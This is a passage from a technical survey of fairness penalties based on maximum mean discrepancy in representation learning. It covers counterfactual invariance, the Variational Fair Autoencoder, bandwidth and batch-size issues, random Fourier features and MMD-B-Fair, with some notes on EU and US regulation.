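To derive the table, let W be the part of X that A does not influence. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only W. If the label Y causes the features, groups with different base rates also differ in W, but only because W depends on Y. Marginal matching therefore penalises the use of W, while conditional matching does not, because the difference disappears among people with the same label.

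If the features cause the label and the association comes from confounding, the reverse holds. Take 100 applicants in each group and suppose half of each group has a steady job. Half of group 1, regardless of job, also has family who could help with repayments, but nobody in group 0 does. Applicants repay if they have a steady job or family help. Steady jobs are equally common in the two groups, so a marginal penalty doesn't make the encoder discard this feature. But all 50 people who repay in group 0 have steady jobs, compared with 50 of the 75 (67%) who repay in group 1. A conditional penalty therefore makes the encoder discard some of the information about steady jobs, a useful feature that A doesn't affect.

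Applying the table to records about people is harder than the examples suggest. A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved, and it approved them based on their features, X. Veitch and colleagues model selection that depends on A and Y, not on X. They also assume that W is statistically independent of A unless Y or selection connects them. If another common cause links the two, their procedure discards more information than necessary. They note that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic goal and derive the group criterion from it, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

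### Tests on text, and a limit

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with the language model BERT, which they trained with penalty weights between 0 and 128. They applied the penalty to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, using a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10.

Their cleanest test uses Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They drew a random binary A for each review and marked it by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when A = 1. The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then sampled reviews so that Y equalled A 30% of the time, which made the suffixes predictive of the label. Because the rating shapes the text, the conditional penalty is the right choice under their theory.

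To test a model, they swapped the suffixes and counted how often its predicted label changed. Of the 3,699 test reviews, the label changed in 1.4% (about 52) with the conditional penalty and 2.8% (about 104) with the best marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also stabilize the predicted probabilities, but only at very low accuracy. The formula for the conflict between the penalties explains this result. The base rates here are 70% and 30%, so even a model that ignores the suffixes has a marginal penalty of 0.4 times the separation between its scores for the two labels.

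In a more natural test, Veitch and colleagues used the sentiment of the review as A, inferring it from the star rating. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", where the product causes the text. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The recommended penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing task. This is probably because a model can equalise the scores of positive and negative reviews by detecting sentiment and correcting for it, which makes it rely on sentiment more.

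The recommended penalty also helped when the association between label and sentiment changed after training. The two agreed 30% of the time in the training data. On helpfulness data where they agreed 80% of the time, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the recommended penalty were more accurate on such shifted data but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

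The third dataset was MNLI, which contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so a model can learn to look for negation. The annotators wrote the sentences to fit a label, so the conditional penalty is again the better choice in theory. It greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did no better than no penalty. When λ was too large, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

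The theory's recommendation held up in every test. But the attributes were suffixes, sentiment and negation words, and the causal direction was far clearer than in census or credit records. Because the penalties acted on predictions, the results also don't show how much information about A remained in BERT's internal representation.

A low penalty also guarantees little about individuals. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove the stronger result that no set of independences bounds how often a yes/no prediction would change with A. To put their argument in terms of loans, suppose a lender approves half of the men and half of the women. It might be that half of the applicants would be approved and the rest rejected whatever their sex. Or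 half might be approved only if they were men, and the other half only if they were women. The approval rates are the same in both cases, even though sex affects nobody's decision in the first and everybody's in the second.

The approval rate alone can narrow the range. If the lender approves 10% of each group, the decision can depend on sex for at most 20% of applicants. The independence does not tighten this limit.

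Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that A influences. If A influences every column, only a constant prediction is invariant. This result concerns exact invariance, so it doesn't rule out models whose predictions rarely change when A does, like those that Veitch and colleagues trained. But a low MMD doesn't show how often individual predictions change, so a developer who cares about individual decisions has to measure this by altering inputs, as Veitch and colleagues did with suffixes and adjectives.

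### An encoder that takes A as input

The encoders described so far compute Z from X alone. The encoder in the Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues also takes A as input, which seems counterintuitive when the goal is to remove information about A from Z.

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses X into Z and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each component of Z, and the model draws Z at random from the normal distribution that they define. Louizos and colleagues assume that each person's features come from two independent sources, A and Z, and they give both to the decoder. Training maximises a lower bound on how probable the model makes the data:

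log p(x given a) ≥ E[log p(x given z, a)] − KL(q(z given x, a), p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution of Z for one person, and p(z) is the prior, the same standard normal distribution for both groups. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior.

This design discourages the encoder from storing A. The decoder already receives A, so a copy of it in Z wouldn't improve the reconstruction but would raise the KL term. The encoder also receives A, so it can subtract A's effects. Suppose men work 42 hours a week on average and women 36. For a man who works 46 hours and a woman who works 40, the encoder can store the same value, "four hours above the average for their sex", and the decoder can add the right average back. Without A, the encoder would have to infer sex from other columns, and its mistakes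 would reduce accuracy.

Training on X and A alone can produce a representation that is useless for predicting Y when Y and A are correlated. Louizos and colleagues therefore add the label to the model. They treat Z as generated from Y and a second hidden vector, which covers the variation that Y doesn't explain. They also train a classifier to predict Y from Z, jointly with the rest of the model.

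The label brings the leak back. Whatever makes Z informative about Y also makes it informative about A when the two are correlated. The prior doesn't prevent this, because the KL term is only one cost among several, and training accepts a higher KL in exchange for better predictions. Louizos and colleagues therefore subtract a marginal MMD penalty:

objective = bound with the label terms − λ · MMD²(Z given A = 0, Z given A = 1)

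They approximate the MMD with random features, which avoids comparing every pair of people. They also make predictions from a random draw of Z instead of its mean, because they found that the noise helps to hide A. Noise in Z can destroy some of the fine patterns that a Gaussian kernel misses. But a recipient who gets the mean of Z for each person, or many draws for the same person to average, could recover the fine detail.

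The design has a practical price. Someone has to supply A for every new applicant, not only for the people in the training data.

### What the Variational Fair Autoencoder achieved

Louizos and colleagues probed each representation with a logistic regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which can also find nonlinear patterns. On the Adult dataset, Zemel and colleagues' 2013 prototype method had both the highest accuracy and the smallest gap between men's and women's predictions, but the random forest could recover sex from its representation. The Variational Fair Autoencoder did best at hiding sex while keeping most of the predictive information, and its MMD term considerably reduced the gap in predictions.

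Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, compare the same model with and without an MMD term, using the same network sizes and data splits. On Adult, adding the term reduced the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Always guessing the more common label gives 75.0%, so the penalty removed a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing. A logistic-regression probe for sex scored 66.1% without the MMD term and 67.4% with it, while always guessing "man" scores 67.0%. The probe therefore detected no information about sex in either representation, although the gap in predictions showed that the representation trained without the penalty did contain some.

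On Heritage Health, only 15% of patients went to hospital, and every model seemed to predict "no hospital stay" for everyone, so accuracy on Y can't show how much the penalty hurts prediction. Without the MMD term, both probes, a random forest and a logistic regression, could recover the patient's age group. With it, the random forest still beat guessing but the logistic regression did not. On German credit, Botros and Tomczak found that the penalty reduced the gap from 2.7 to 0.6 points with no loss of accuracy, but a two-point change means little on a dataset this small.

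The most striking result comes from the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from different directions. Y is the person's identity, and A is one of five light positions.

| Representation | Logistic regression, lighting | Random forest, lighting | Accuracy on identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96.1% | 95.2% | 78% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 56.5% | 43.5% | 84.6% |

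Removing information about lighting improved recognition, because the direction of the light is unrelated to who is in the picture. An ordinary neural network with an MMD penalty reached 82%. The gain doesn't carry over to predictions about people when A and Y are correlated, since removing A then removes some information about Y. The method also didn't remove lighting completely, since both probes were right far more often than the 20% expected from guessing if the five positions were equally common.

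The simpler probe was more accurate here, as it was when Louizos and colleagues trained the model to hide which of two product categories an Amazon review came from. Over 12 pairs of categories, logistic regression recovered the category 56% to 60% of the time and the random forest 53% to 56%. A linear model may therefore still recover an attribute when a random forest does poorly.

### More than two groups

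With several groups, the obvious penalty adds up the MMD between every pair. Five groups have 10 pairs and 20 groups have 190. Louizos and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population, which needs only one term per group:

penalty = Σₖ MMD²(Z given A = k, Z)

If every term is zero, every group has the same distribution as the population, so the groups all match one another.

In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) compute only one distance, however many groups there are. At each training step they draw the same number of people from every group, split each group's sample at a random point, and put the first parts in one batch and the remainders in another. The two batches then contain the groups in different proportions. The penalty is the distance between the batches, which have the same distribution if all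 the groups do and usually differ if the groups differ.

Mixed batches did much better than pairwise penalties on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. When Chevalley and colleagues tested models on a style absent from training, average accuracy was 23.4% with pairwise MMD penalties and 38.9% with mixed batches. But a model with no penalty reached 40.6%, so mixing mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that pairwise penalties caused.

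With two groups, mixing amounts to a weaker penalty. If group 0 makes up a share w of one batch and w′ of the other, the feature averages of the batches differ by (w − w′)(m₀ − m₁), so the MMD between the batches is |w − w′| times the ordinary MMD. Chevalley and colleagues report that their method reached 85.0% accuracy on Adult, against 81.3% for the Variational Fair Autoencoder, and suggest that it may offer a better trade-off. A probe predicted sex with 69.8% accuracy from their representation, but did no better than guessing, at 67.0%, from the autoencoder's. A smaller λ should also raise both task and probe accuracy. An adversarial method in the same comparison reached 84.6% with a probe accuracy of 65.5%, which looks like at least as good a compromise.

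The synthetic experiment by Chevalley and colleagues also shows the risk of large weights. They generated three features from two independent coin flips, Y and A. One feature was Y plus random noise, so it was unrelated to A. At λ = 10, a probe's accuracy on A fell to 50%, but accuracy on Y also fell, to 54.2%. They attribute the loss to a strong correlation between Y and A, but their equations make the two independent. An encoder that passed on only the feature unrelated to A would hide A perfectly and allow about 69% accuracy on Y, so the penalty removed information about Y that the encoder could have kept while hiding A.

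### Continuous attributes

For an attribute such as age, most developers divide people into bins. A split at 70 puts a 69-year-old in the same group as a 20-year-old and in a different group from a 71-year-old. Matching the two bins also does not stop Z from revealing age within each bin. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) avoids bins by using a penalty that averages, over all values a, the MMD between people with A = a and the whole population.

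The difficulty is that a precisely recorded attribute gives at most one person for each value. Kong and colleagues solve this by borrowing people with similar values. For each person i, they compare a weighted average of everyone else, in which people of similar age count for more, with a plain average of everyone else. A second kernel K supplies the weights. If K is Gaussian with a bandwidth of five years, then for a 40-year-old, someone aged 45 counts 0.61 times as much as another 40-year-old. The difference between the two averages gives person j the coefficient

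cᵢⱼ = K(aᵢ, aⱼ) / Σₘ K(aᵢ, aₘ) − 1/(n − 1)

where m runs over everyone except i. With the usual kernel k on representations, the penalty is

(1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼ Σₗ cᵢⱼ cᵢₗ k(zⱼ, zₗ) )

where j and l also leave out i. The ready formula is the reason Kong and colleagues chose the MMD. With the Wasserstein distance, they would have to solve a separate maximisation problem for every person at each step.

If the bandwidth of K is very wide, everyone gets the same weight, each coefficient becomes 1/(n − 1) − 1/(n − 1) = 0, and the penalty vanishes whatever Z contains. If it is very narrow, each weighted average depends on only one or two people and is mostly noise. Kong and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows, but not too quickly, and that the rate of convergence doesn't depend on how many numbers Z contains.

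They also extend the two-group guarantee to age. The gap at each age is the absolute difference between the average score at that age and the overall average score. For any head whose scoring function has a norm of at most 1, the average gap over all ages can't exceed the true value of the penalty. If a head is only within ε of such a function, the limit rises by 2ε. As before, the guarantee covers average scores, not yes/no decisions. Because it averages over ages, a rare age group could face a large gap while the penalty stays small. For equal opportunity, Kong and colleagues compute the same penalty only among people with Y = 1.

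### When few people have a recorded attribute

All these penalties require A for the people being compared, and many organisations have never collected it. Botros and Tomczak tested the case where only 5% of the training records include A. Their model predicts A for everyone else from X and trains on those predictions. On Adult, the MMD penalty reduced the gap in average predictions from 11.4 to 8.1 points, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.5%. With A known for everyone, the gap with the penalty was 2.5 points at almost the same accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because they gave prediction errors 20 times more weight in the 5% experiment. But sparse labels should hurt the MMD, since a batch of 100 people would include only about five with a known attribute.

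A penalty on mutual information worked better, leaving a gap of 5.6 points at 82.0% accuracy. This penalty measures how much the encoder's output for the same X changes when A changes, so a value of zero doesn't mean that Z hides A. An encoder that never sees A always scores zero, even if it copies working hours and occupation into Z.

The law also limits the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, added Article 4a, on using sensitive data to correct bias, to the AI Act. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and they must secure the personal data, limit its re-use and delete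 it once the bias is corrected. Article 4a extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The special categories include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary data-protection rules. A penalty that uses A only in training fits these conditions better than an encoder that needs A for every new applicant.

In the United States, a credit rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 reduces the legal pressure on lenders to close such gaps. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule effectively ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy has unequal results. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. None of its main changes addresses using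 A to train a model. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

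## Computing the penalty during training

Every update to the encoder changes every representation, so computing the exact MMD over a whole dataset at each step would be slow. Training instead estimates it from a batch of a few dozen to a few thousand people. One step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of people with their inputs X, labels Y and protected attribute A.
2. Encode each person: zᵢ = f(xᵢ).
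3. Compute the average prediction error of h(zᵢ) against yᵢ.
4. Split the representations into the n₀ with A = 0 and the n₁ with A = 1. For conditional matching, split by Y as well, and do steps 5 and 6 once for each label.
5. Compute three kernel matrices: K₀₀ (all pairs within group 0), K₁₁ (all pairs within group 1) and K₀₁ (all pairs across the groups).
6. Compute the penalty, leaving out the diagonals of K₀₀ and K₁₁: P = sum(K₀₀)/(n₀(n₀ − 1)) + sum(K₁₁)/(n₁(n₁ − 1)) − 2·sum(K₀₁)/(n₀n₁). For conditional matching, add the results for the two labels.
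7. Compute the loss: error + λ·P.
8. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights of f and h, and change both slightly in the direction that lowers it.

P is the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. Taking its square root would cause trouble, because the estimate can be negative and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero.

The extra computation is usually small. *FairSplit* (2026), which uses a related kernel penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), took 17% to 22% longer to train than an ordinary model. On images, a single pass over the data at the start accounted for most of the extra time.

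### Choosing the bandwidth

In the earlier four-point example, with group 0 at {0, 1} and group 1 at {1, 2}, the biased squared MMD simplifies to (1 − exp(−2/σ²))/2. The table gives its value at three bandwidths. The last column gives the slope that training follows, which is how fast this value falls as the person at 2 moves towards the others.

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD | Slope for the person at 2 |
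|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1 the penalty is largest but has no effect. No two people are close enough for a small move to change their similarity, so the slope is zero at any numerical precision used in training. At a bandwidth of 10 the slope is about 14 times smaller than at 1, so λ would have to be about 14 times larger to pull this person equally hard. A value of λ tuned at one bandwidth therefore does not carry over to another, and readers cannot repeat a paper's training if it reports λ without the bandwidth.

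Raising λ doesn't fully make up for a wide bandwidth. When σ is much larger than the distances between people's representations, the squared MMD is close to the squared difference between the group means divided by σ², which here is 1/100. The Gaussian kernel then behaves like a linear one, so the penalty is nearly unaffected by group differences that leave the means equal.

The usual way to choose σ is the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between all pairs of people in the pooled sample. In the example, the six distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so σ = 1. In *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) call it a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theoretical understanding of why it works.

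When Z has many components, the heuristic can pick a bandwidth so wide that the penalty barely registers a difference in one of them. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the heuristic's squared bandwidth is roughly twice the sum of the variances of all the components. For 16 components with variance 1, σ is about 5.7, while each component has a standard deviation of only 1. Suppose 15 components have the same normal distribution in both groups, and the other is −1 or 1 for men and 0 for women, as in the earlier example of groups with equal averages. The squared MMD is 0.355 when computed on that component alone with a bandwidth of 1, but about 0.0005 when computed on all 16 with the heuristic's bandwidth.

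### Adding several kernels

A developer who doesn't know which scale matters can sum kernels with different bandwidths. The squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs, so the penalty has a useful slope if any one of them does. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use the MMD to remove gender and race from the vectors that language models compute for words and texts. They sum five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2 times the root mean squared distance between pairs, which is close to the median heuristic's choice.

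For the 16-component example, those five kernels give a total of about 0.003, seven times the value for one kernel but still tiny for a difference that lets a head approve half of the men and no women. Narrower kernels have limited effect because few people have a close neighbour in 16 dimensions. Keeping the number of components in Z small is therefore a partial remedy. Adding kernels also changes the scale of the penalty. In the four-point example, the five kernels sum to 2.04, against 0.39 for the kernel with multiplier 1 alone, so a developer should average them or retune λ.

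In published experiments, the choice of kernel and bandwidth has mattered less than these examples suggest. Saillenfest and Lemberger got results of similar size with a single kernel, and using more than two brought only marginal gains. Kong and colleagues found that their method for continuous attributes was not sensitive to the bandwidth or the kernel in the MMD. *FairSplit* tried bandwidths from 2 to 10 on celebrity photographs, and each one cut the demographic parity gap by 53% to 65%. A Laplacian kernel at the same penalty weight cut it by only 33%. The result shows that a reasonable bandwidth needn't be exact, but the tests covered only a fivefold range, so they don't show that any bandwidth will work.

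A Gaussian kernel can also do poorly on the simplest difference, a shift in the means. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that their penalty was poor at removing strong linear signals. When they first removed these with a separate linear method, a probe's accuracy on the gender associations of words fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%, even though the new representation kept 125 dimensions instead of 75. Adding a linear kernel to the sum would be a natural way to similarly penalize differences in the means during training.

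### Encoders that lower the penalty by changing scale

With a fixed bandwidth σ, an encoder can lower the MMD by shrinking Z. Recomputing σ from the current representations stops shrinkage from lowering the reported value, but the gradient still pushes towards a smaller Z if the software treats σ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. As Z shrinks, so does the recomputed σ, and the next step pushes Z to shrink again. Differentiating through σ as well removes this pressure, because the gradient then reflects that rescaling all of Z leaves the penalty unchanged.

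Changing the bandwidth during training also makes progress harder to track. *Adaptive generative moment matching networks for improved learning of dependence structures* (2025), which trains networks to generate data by minimising an MMD, notes that updating the bandwidths changes the loss itself, so the training loss alone isn't enough to decide when to stop. It therefore tracks progress with a second MMD whose bandwidth is fixed. If the encoder can rescale Z, this second MMD should use standardised representations.

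With the median heuristic, the penalty can also miss information about sex that is easy to read from Z. Suppose Z has two components, one recording sex as 0 or 1 and the other an unrelated normal variable with a standard deviation of 100. The median distance is about 95, almost all of it due to the second component. At that bandwidth the squared MMD is only about 0.00006, even though the first component reveals each person's sex. Dividing each component by its standard deviation before computing the penalty prevents this. An encoder could still hide sex in a tiny difference between two nearly equal components, and preventing that requires removing the correlations between components as well.

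Some designs limit rescaling from the start. The prior in the Variational Fair Autoencoder penalises a Z that is much narrower than a standard normal distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger allow only orthogonal projections, partly to rule out trivial solutions such as mapping everyone to the same point. These projections drop some directions and leave distances in the remaining ones unchanged. This makes the method less flexible, so they had to drop many dimensions to remove information about race from representations of tweets, and accuracy on sentiment fell.

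Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, argue that the MMD is sensitive to scale because it isn't normalised. Their alternative uses the same three kernel means but takes logarithms:

log(mean within group 0) + log(mean within group 1) − 2·log(mean between the groups)

This compares the directions of the two average feature lists and ignores their lengths, but it still has the bandwidth problem. In the four-point example, it gives 1.39, 0.63 and 0.010 at bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10, so an encoder can lower this penalty just as easily by shrinking Z by a factor of ten.

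### Small batches and rare cells

Conditional matching splits each batch into four cells, one for each combination of A and Y, and the smallest is often nearly empty. In Adult, the smallest cell is high-earning women, who make up about 3.7% of the rows. A random batch of 64 contains two or three of them on average. About 31% of such batches contain fewer than two, which makes step 6 divide by zero, and about 9% contain none.

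The next table shows what happens in a typical batch when the penalty should be zero. In this example, Z is a single number with a standard normal distribution in every cell, and the bandwidth is 1.

| Label | Women / men in the batch | Average of the biased estimate | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 2 / 13 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $50,000 or below | 19 / 30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

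If the women's mean were one standard deviation from the men's, the true squared MMD would be 0.18. Among high earners, the noise in a single batch exceeds that. The biased estimate averages 0.24 even when the groups do not differ, so in cells this small its tendency to squeeze each cell's members together is no longer slight.

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, show that when two groups have the same distribution, the random error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. Drawing more men therefore hardly helps when women are the smaller group. With equal groups of n people, the variance of the paired version of the estimate has one part proportional to 1/n, which disappears when the groups have the same distribution, and another roughly proportional to 1/n². The noise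 therefore falls quickly with n near the end of successful training, and more slowly while the groups still differ.

Larger batches directly reduce this variation. In a batch of 2,048, about 76 people are high-earning women, and the standard deviation in the table's first row falls from 0.29 to 0.006. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, and so do the time and memory needed. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 to remove gender and 2,048 to remove race. They report that batches of 512 still worked, with slightly worse results.

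A remedy that needs less computation is to draw a fixed number of people from each cell. The MMD compares distributions, so the penalty doesn't depend on how common each cell is in the population. With 16 people from each of the four cells, the batch still has 64 people, but the standard deviation is about 0.05 for both labels. The prediction error must then be weighted to restore the true proportions, so each high-earning woman counts as 0.037 × 64/16, or about 0.15, of a person. The same few high-earning women also come up more often in training, which makes overfitting to them more likely.

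### Gradients that are correct on average

Training can tolerate noisy gradient estimates because stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes many small steps, and errors in different directions largely cancel. But errors in the same direction at every step add up. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn therefore look for a gradient estimate that equals the true gradient on average. They match the groups' scores instead of Z, but the same argument applies to Z.

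The unbiased squared MMD gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient, provided that every batch contains at least two people from each group. A random batch of fixed size may not. Rychener and colleagues handle a stream of arriving records by extending the batch until both groups have two members, but this biases the estimate of the prediction error. The extension stops when the scarce group gets its second member, so an extended batch always ends with someone from that group, which is therefore overrepresented.

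Rychener and colleagues correct this with weights. If a batch grows beyond its target size to N people, each of the two scarce members gets the weight N/(2(N − 1)), and everyone else gets N/(N − 1). After division by N, the two scarce members together count as one person out of N − 1, which matches the batch before the last arrival, when it had exactly one scarce member. They prove that these weights make the gradient of the whole loss (error plus λ times squared MMD) unbiased. The proof relies on the square, so it doesn't extend to the unsquared MMD.

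For a fixed dataset, a simpler solution is to draw from each group separately, in proportion to its share of the data, so the batch size never varies and needs no correction. Rychener and colleagues used this method for all their experiments on real data, with batches of 2,048 on Adult and COMPAS.

Their kernel also avoids choosing a bandwidth. It is built from plain distances, and it makes the squared MMD equal to

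(mean distance between the groups) − ½ (mean distance within group 0) − ½ (mean distance within group 1)

For the four-point example, with self-comparisons included, this is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If all the points shrink by a factor of ten, the value falls to 0.05, so with this kernel an encoder can still lower the penalty by shrinking Z. The problem is less serious for predicted probabilities, because the prediction error determines their scale.

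To show why bias matters, Rychener and colleagues trained on simulated data that arrived one record at a time and changed its pattern after 2,000 records. They compared this MMD with a Wasserstein penalty, for which they had no unbiased gradient. With the Wasserstein penalty, a target batch size of 4 learned quickly but levelled off at a higher test loss after the change, while a batch size of 50 learned slowly and kept improving. With the MMD, the smaller batch learned faster and also reached a lower test loss after the change. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bias, because it changes the distance too. Comparing the biased and unbiased MMD would have isolated it.

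On real data, they summarised each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against unfairness, where 1 is perfect. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between the groups' approval rates at any cutoff. On Adult, their method scored 0.84, against 0.80 and 0.77 for two competitors. On COMPAS, it scored 0.66, against 0.67 for a method that uses the whole dataset at every step, but it trained in 10 seconds instead of 38 minutes.

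### Random Fourier features

For large batches, random Fourier features avoid the need to compare every pair. The squared MMD is a weighted sum over all frequencies, and the features estimate it from a random sample of those frequencies. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) credits Zhao and Meng (2015) with first applying these features to the MMD, and Louizos and colleagues used them in the Variational Fair Autoencoder.

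For the kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), draw D vectors wⱼ whose entries are standard normal, and D phases bⱼ spread evenly between 0 and 2π. Each person then gets D features:

ψⱼ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(wⱼ·z/σ + bⱼ)

The penalty is the squared distance between the two groups' average features. This works because the product of two people's values for a feature, summed over all D features, equals the kernel on average. For each feature, averaging the product over the phase leaves cos(w·(z − z′)/σ)/D, and averaging that over the normal vector w gives exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²)/D. With D = 500, the number Louizos and colleagues used, the random error in any one similarity has a standard deviation below 0.05.

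Anyone copying the formula from their paper should check the scale. They write the kernel as exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), so γ = 1/(2σ²) and w·z should be multiplied by 1/σ = √(2γ). The paper prints √(2/γ), which is correct for the kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/γ). The two factors are equal only at γ = 1. For a bandwidth σ of 5, γ is 0.02 and the correct factor is 0.2, but the printed formula gives 10. Code that uses it would have a bandwidth of 0.1, which could leave the penalty with almost no useful gradient.

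Louizos and colleagues describe the approximation as typically much faster than the full MMD, but the speedup depends on batch size. For a batch of 64 people, the full MMD compares 2,016 pairs, while the approximation computes 32,000 cosines if it uses 500 features per person. The approximation starts to save work at about 1,000 people. At 8,192, it computes 4.1 million cosines, while the full MMD compares 33.6 million pairs.

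A fixed set of frequencies also weakens the guarantee. The Gaussian kernel gives weight to every frequency, but a sample of 500 frequencies can miss a difference entirely. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) proves that a test built on these features is sure to detect any given difference as the sample grows only if the number of features keeps growing too. An encoder trained against one fixed set could learn to encode information about A in ways those frequencies don't detect. Drawing new frequencies at each step prevents this, and the average penalty then equals the exact biased estimate. That estimate still includes self-comparisons, so small cells need the unbiased version, which *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* also describes.

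### MMD-B-Fair: penalising the power of a test

The size of an MMD is hard to interpret because it depends on the kernel and on how much the estimate varies. Deka and Sutherland instead use the power of a statistical test, which is the probability that the test detects a difference between two groups' representations. Their method, MMD-B-Fair, trains the encoder to make this power low when the groups are defined by A and high when they are defined by Y.

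The obvious test shuffles people between the groups many times to find out how large an MMD chance alone produces, and uses this as its threshold. Deka and Sutherland found it a poor training target. It needed perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications, and training could rarely push the power for A below about 0.5. They use the power of a block test instead, which divides the sample into b blocks, estimates the squared MMD in each and averages the results. An average of many independent estimates is approximately normal, so the power has a simple formula:

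power ≈ Φ(√b · MMD²/√V − t)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V is the variance of the estimate in one block, and t is 1.645 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The power is 5% if the groups match and approaches 100% as they separate. Training estimates MMD² and V from the kernel matrices of an ordinary batch of 64 and puts them into the formula, without ever forming the blocks.

With the penalty weight written as λ, the full loss is

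error + λ · (power to detect A) − (power to detect Y)

The loss computes each power with a grid of Gaussian kernels and uses the highest value. The encoder therefore has to hide the groups at whichever bandwidth in the grid best separates them. The marginal version never needs A and Y for the same person, so it can learn them from separate sets of people. It works poorly when A and Y are strongly correlated, because the encoder then has to hide and reveal nearly the same difference. The conditional version measures the power to detect A within each label and adds up the results.

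Deka and Sutherland tested λ from 0 to 10,000, with ten runs per setting. On Adult, the conditional version beat four other methods, combining high accuracy with small gaps. On COMPAS and Heritage Health, both versions did about as well as sIPM, the closest competitor, which compares the groups using a sigmoid function instead of a kernel. The Adult test set is unusual because sex and income are independent in it, although they are strongly related in the training data. With equal base rates, even a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity, so the Adult result measures robustness to a change in the population more than how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness in the original one.

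The ablation on Adult, which removed parts of the loss one at a time, is the most useful result for anyone choosing a penalty. Accuracy was poor without the prediction error, and the fairness measures got slightly worse at high accuracy without the power to detect Y. When the power to detect A was also replaced with the ratio MMD²/√V, the representation became perfectly fair but predicted income no better than chance.

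One likely reason is that power can't exceed 1, so it adds at most λ to the loss, whereas the ratio has no such limit. The ratio also divides by a standard deviation that shrinks as the groups come together, so it can keep influencing training after the difference has become negligible. The result is therefore evidence against using that ratio at the weights they tried, but not against the ordinary squared MMD, which kept most of the accuracy on Adult in the Variational Fair Autoencoder.

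Deka and Sutherland then trained neural-network probes to recover A. For both versions of their method and for sIPM, the probes did no better than always guessing the larger group, which is right 50% of the time on Adult's test set, 66% on COMPAS and 76% on Heritage Health. Even under strong penalties, probes reached 100% accuracy on representations from LAFTR, an adversarial method, and FCRL, which limits mutual information. A two-sample test with a kernel trained to find differences was far more sensitive than the probes, so the probes' failure to recover A didn't mean that the groups' representations matched.

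The transfer experiment most closely resembles sharing Z with other companies. Deka and Sutherland trained encoders on Heritage Health to predict the Charlson index while hiding age. They then trained classifiers without a fairness penalty to predict five groups of medical conditions from Z. The table averages their results over the five tasks. CFAIR is the adversarial method of Zhao and colleagues.

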